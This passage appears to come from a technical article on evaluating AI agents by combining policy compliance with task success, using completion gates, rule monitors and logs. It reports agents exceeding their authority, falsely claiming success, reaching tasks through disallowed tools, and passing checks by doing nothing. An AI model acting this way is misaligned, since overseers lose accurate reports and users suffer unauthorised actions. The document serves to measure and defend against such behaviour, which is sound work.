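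Reporting $j$ directly avoids the guesswork. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, introduced a joint rate called completion under policy for agents that use websites. If $C_t$ is 1 when the agent completes task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is the number of violations, the score over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0].$$

An agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a policy or leaves the task unfinished. Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The rate of completion without violations was 18.2% for tasks with one policy and 7.1% for tasks with five or more. Some of that drop may be due to harder tasks, since Levy and colleagues did not vary the number of policies on the same task in this comparison.

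A joint rate can be very low even when compliance is high. In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that watches a web agent's reasoning and suggests corrections. On the user-consent policies of ST-WebAgentBench, it raised compliance from 88.7% to 92.5% and completion under policy from 3.4% to 4.7%. If both rates are shares of the same runs, the agent followed the policies but failed the task in nearly 88% of the runs with the system.

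The joint rate alone doesn't show whether the other runs broke a rule, failed the task, or did both. With $c$, $s$ and $j$, a reader can work out the remaining three cells: $s-j$ for corrupt success, $c-j$ for compliant failure and $1-c-s+j$ for violating failure.

### Clean success when there is a tempting shortcut

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks in which an agent can do what the user asks within its authority, but can also exceed that authority in a way that looks useful. In one task, the agent has to create a poll to schedule a meeting for the user, check the votes and close the poll. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all this but also took three unauthorised actions, including sending calendar invitations in the user's name.

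A program compared the agent's calls with a prepared list to detect unauthorised ones, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. Eight models attempted each task up to four times. On average, 33.7% of the runs on a task were clean successes, and 86.2% of the 644 tasks analysed had at least one clean success.

The second percentage shows that most of the tasks can be done without exceeding the agent's authority, but it doesn't measure how reliably agents do so. If each attempt at a task had only a 5% chance of clean success, 32 attempts would still have about an 81% chance of producing at least one. Of the 89 tasks without a clean success, models never completed 54 and completed the other 35 only by exceeding their authority.

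Models that completed more tasks also tended to exceed their authority more often. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 2.9% of its runs, the lowest rate of the 13 models in the main comparison, but it succeeded in only 25.9% of its compliant runs. Changing the software around a model can involve the same trade-off. Splitting Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's work into a planning stage and an execution stage cut the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 61% to 8%, but it also cut the joint success rate from 37% to about 21%.

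The researchers warn against estimating the joint rate by multiplying the two separate rates, because that assumes compliance and success are independent. In their own results, the error would have been small, at most 1.5 percentage points for any of the 13 models. In CRM-Agent-Bench, where success includes obeying the prohibitions, multiplying would give 61%, but the true rate is 66.8%.

The tasks were designed to tempt agents, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Some tasks may also be faulty. A human reviewer checked 20 of them and found a workable authorised route in only 14.

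### When success already implies compliance

If an agent that breaks a rule nearly always ends in the wrong state, an outcome check might make the rules seem unnecessary. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Yu trained agents on the verdicts of the NOMOS gate and similar rule checks, and counted how many successful runs contained a violation.

| Runs | Successes | Successes with a violation |
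|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, gate on | 152 | 1 (0.7%) |
| τ²-bench airline, gate off | 189 | 10 (5.3%) |
| τ²-bench airline, earlier runs of gemma-4-26B without a gate | 98 | 17 (17.3%) |
| AgentDojo, gate off | 570 | 71 (12.5%) |

On the airline tasks, a forbidden change often leaves the database in the wrong state, so the outcome check also catches the broken rule. The outcome check can't catch a skipped confirmation if the customer wanted the change. In the first row, the gate also blocked many violations before they could end up in a successful run. But the two sets of airline runs without a gate still differ by 12 points, so the form of the outcome check can't be the whole explanation.

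AgentDojo's success check can pass a run in which the agent completes the user's task but also carries out the attacker's instruction. In 26 of the 71 violations, the agent was not at fault because the gate's rules rejected the change the user had requested. Excluding those cases, about 8% of the successful runs contained a violation.

Even if every successful run followed the rules, the shop would still need them to limit the damage from failed runs. On 20 airline tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded in 21.7% of its runs, and 88.5% of its changes to the database broke the policy. An outcome check can mark a run as failed only after the agent has changed the bookings.

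Yu's results also show that a joint rate is only as reliable as its outcome check. After one kind of training, an agent made no changes to the database in any of 60 airline runs. It had no violations and succeeded in 31.7% of the runs, ten points more than the untrained model, because doing nothing passes many airline tasks. The joint rate counts all of these successes as clean.

### Rules before each action, postconditions at the end

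A shop can use both kinds of check in one loop:

1. Once the request is clear, the shop's software fills in the template of postconditions, which has a separate version for justified refusals, and the customer or an employee confirms the order and the amount.
2. The rule monitor checks each tool call before it runs.
3. When the agent proposes to finish, the software holds back its final message and checks the postconditions.
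4. The check returns pass, fail or unknown.
5. After a pass, the customer receives the message. Otherwise, the software waits, lets the agent try again, undoes an action or hands the case to a person.
6. If the agent reaches a limit on time or attempts, a person takes over.

The third step is a completion gate, a check that a run must pass before the shop accepts it as finished. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, explain why the agent should not make this decision. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 87 tasks that involve using tools and producing files. The agents satisfied 80% to 86% of the individual directions, but the share of runs they claimed to have finished was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests. In at least that share of all runs, the agent claimed to have finished but the run failed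 the tests.

For the same reason, the agent shouldn't write the postconditions. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), an operator sets the postconditions, a deadline and a plan for handling failure before the agent receives the task. A separate program reads the state, and the agent can't alter the program's result.

The rule monitor should also check each new call against what has actually happened, while a separate log keeps the blocked attempts. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes an attempt from its effect. If the agent tries to open order A17 before identifying the customer and the monitor blocks the call, the log should record the attempt, but the agent has not opened the order. If the monitor treated the attempt as a permanent violation and blocked every later call, the agent couldn't correct its mistake. If it cleared its memory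 after each block, it could lose the record that the customer had withdrawn her consent.

The three verdicts call for different responses:

| Verdict | What it means | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The state satisfies every postcondition | Sends the agent's message and closes the case |
| Fail | The state is readable, and a postcondition is false at the deadline | Lets the agent retry, undoes an action or hands over |
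| Unknown | The software can't get enough evidence, perhaps because the database is down | Waits and checks again, then hands over if nothing changes |

Traces B and D are the easiest to repair. The gate detects that the refund is missing and reports this to the agent, which resumes work. Traces C and E already contain a refund of the wrong amount, and the postconditions allow exactly one refund, so the shop has to reverse the $12 or $0 refund before the agent issues the right one, or ask a person to fix it. In trace F, the rule monitor blocks the agent's first attempt to touch the order. If the agent then identifies the customer and completes the refund, the run becomes a clean success like trace A.

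If the shop discovers only after the refund that the agent broke a rule, it shouldn't automatically reverse the payment, because the customer may well be who she claims to be. A person can check her identity first, but the run still counts as a corrupt success whatever the result.

A pass can go out of date, for example if the agent makes another call after the gate confirms the refund but before the case closes. SpecHarness, a system built by Li, Ma and colleagues, marks a result as stale if something it depends on has changed, and as unknown if the system can't tell whether that has happened. In either case, the agent can't finish until a new check passes. SpecHarness blocks completion only for requirements it can check reliably. Vague ones, such as a request for a friendly tone, remain advice to the agent, so a pass doesn't cover them.

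*Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a completion gate is usually hand-written code, so it can be wrong and needs testing like any other monitor. The shop could start by running its gate on all six traces. If the gate passes trace E, the developer will have found the lazy check before a customer does.

### An experiment with a completion gate

Orzechowski and colleagues tested such a gate on a live service that stores files at several independently operated sites. The agent had to copy a file to a named site in one task and delete a file everywhere in the other. Changes take time to spread between the sites, so the service can accept a request long before the result is visible. The deadline was 30 seconds, and a separate program checked the state every three seconds. Seven models attempted each task eight times in each set-up.

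The researchers first ran the tasks without the gate and compared several ways of deciding whether the agent had finished. The agent met the deadline in 33 of the 56 copying runs and 40 of the 56 deletion runs.

| Basis for the decision | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
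| No errors from calls or the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The language model accepted no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the state once worked almost perfectly for copying but badly for deletion. The fifth method, checking repeatedly until the deadline, is not in the table because the other methods were scored against it.

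In 20 of the 21 false reports about copying, the agent had already looked at something, so telling the agents to look before they report would not have been enough. Six times it saw that the file wasn't there and reported success anyway. In other cases, it took an accepted request as proof that the file had arrived, or looked at the size of the whole folder.

The researchers ran 112 copying tasks with the gate in place. In half of them, they slowed the transfer by 35 seconds so that no agent could meet the first deadline.

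| | Normal service | Slowed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 56 | 56 |
| Accepted on the first attempt | 27 | 0 |
| Accepted after recovery | 29 | 53 |
| Ended without confirmation | 0 | 3 |

Later checks contradicted none of the 109 accepted copies, which puts the true rate of contradicted results below about 3.4%. All 50 deletion runs with the gate also ended in an accepted result. The gate raised the cost of running the model by 5% to 17% for the two models with separate bills.

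The gate's response depended on the cause of the failure. If the agent had never made a valid request, the gate called it again with the correct site identifier. If the request was valid but slow, the gate waited. Waiting every time would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal runs, because waiting doesn't help when the agent has never made a valid request. Calling the agent again every time would have restarted it in 39 slowed runs where waiting was enough.

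Some of the improvement came from giving the agents better information. In a separate test without the gate, the researchers told the agents the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and asked them to keep checking. Failures fell from 23 of 56 to 8 of 56. But the agents still claimed success in six of those eight failures, so an independent check was still needed even with clearer instructions.

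The result of zero contradictions shows only that the gate applied its condition reliably. It doesn't show that the condition was strong enough, because the later checks tested the same condition. For copying, that condition was the number of bytes at the target site, so a damaged file of the right length would pass both the gate and the later check.

The software also enforced rules on tool use, blocking all 117 attempts to use tools outside the set allowed for the task. Of these attempts, 64 were calls to a tool that offered another way to place the file. Orzechowski and colleagues conclude that a working system needs controls on both actions and completion. Their experiment fits that conclusion but doesn't test it directly, because they did not compare the combination with rules alone or the gate alone.

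### What to record

A log that lists only violations looks the same for the shop's best run and its most useless one. The table adds the information needed to tell them apart. It counts the fourth rule, about other customers' records, as applying whenever the agent opens a record.

| Trace | Rules broken | Rules that applied | What the agent told the customer | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
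| A | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The refund is done | pass |
| B | none | none | Hello | fail: order open, no refund |
| D | none | 1, 2, 4 | The refund is on its way | fail: no refund |
| F | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The refund is done | pass |

Traces A, B and D all have no violations under "Rules broken". The next column shows that B broke no rules only because none applied, and the last two show that D appeared to succeed but didn't.

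For each tool call, the log should also include the monitor's decision and whether the call took effect. For each outcome check, it should include the postconditions, the values the software read and when it read them. Without the postconditions, a later reader can't tell whether a "pass" required a refund of $120 or accepted any refund record.

A successful retry should not overwrite the first verdict. In the file-copying experiment, every run on the normal service eventually succeeded, but fewer than half did so on the first attempt. A team that kept only the final verdicts would not know that its agent usually needed more than one attempt.

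Evaluators should count runs with an unknown outcome separately. Suppose 60 of 100 runs are compliant and pass, and another 10 are compliant but have an unknown outcome. The joint success rate is between 60% and 70%. Counting the 10 as failures could understate the rate. Leaving them out would give 67% (60 of 90), which is right only if the unknown runs succeed about as often as the others.
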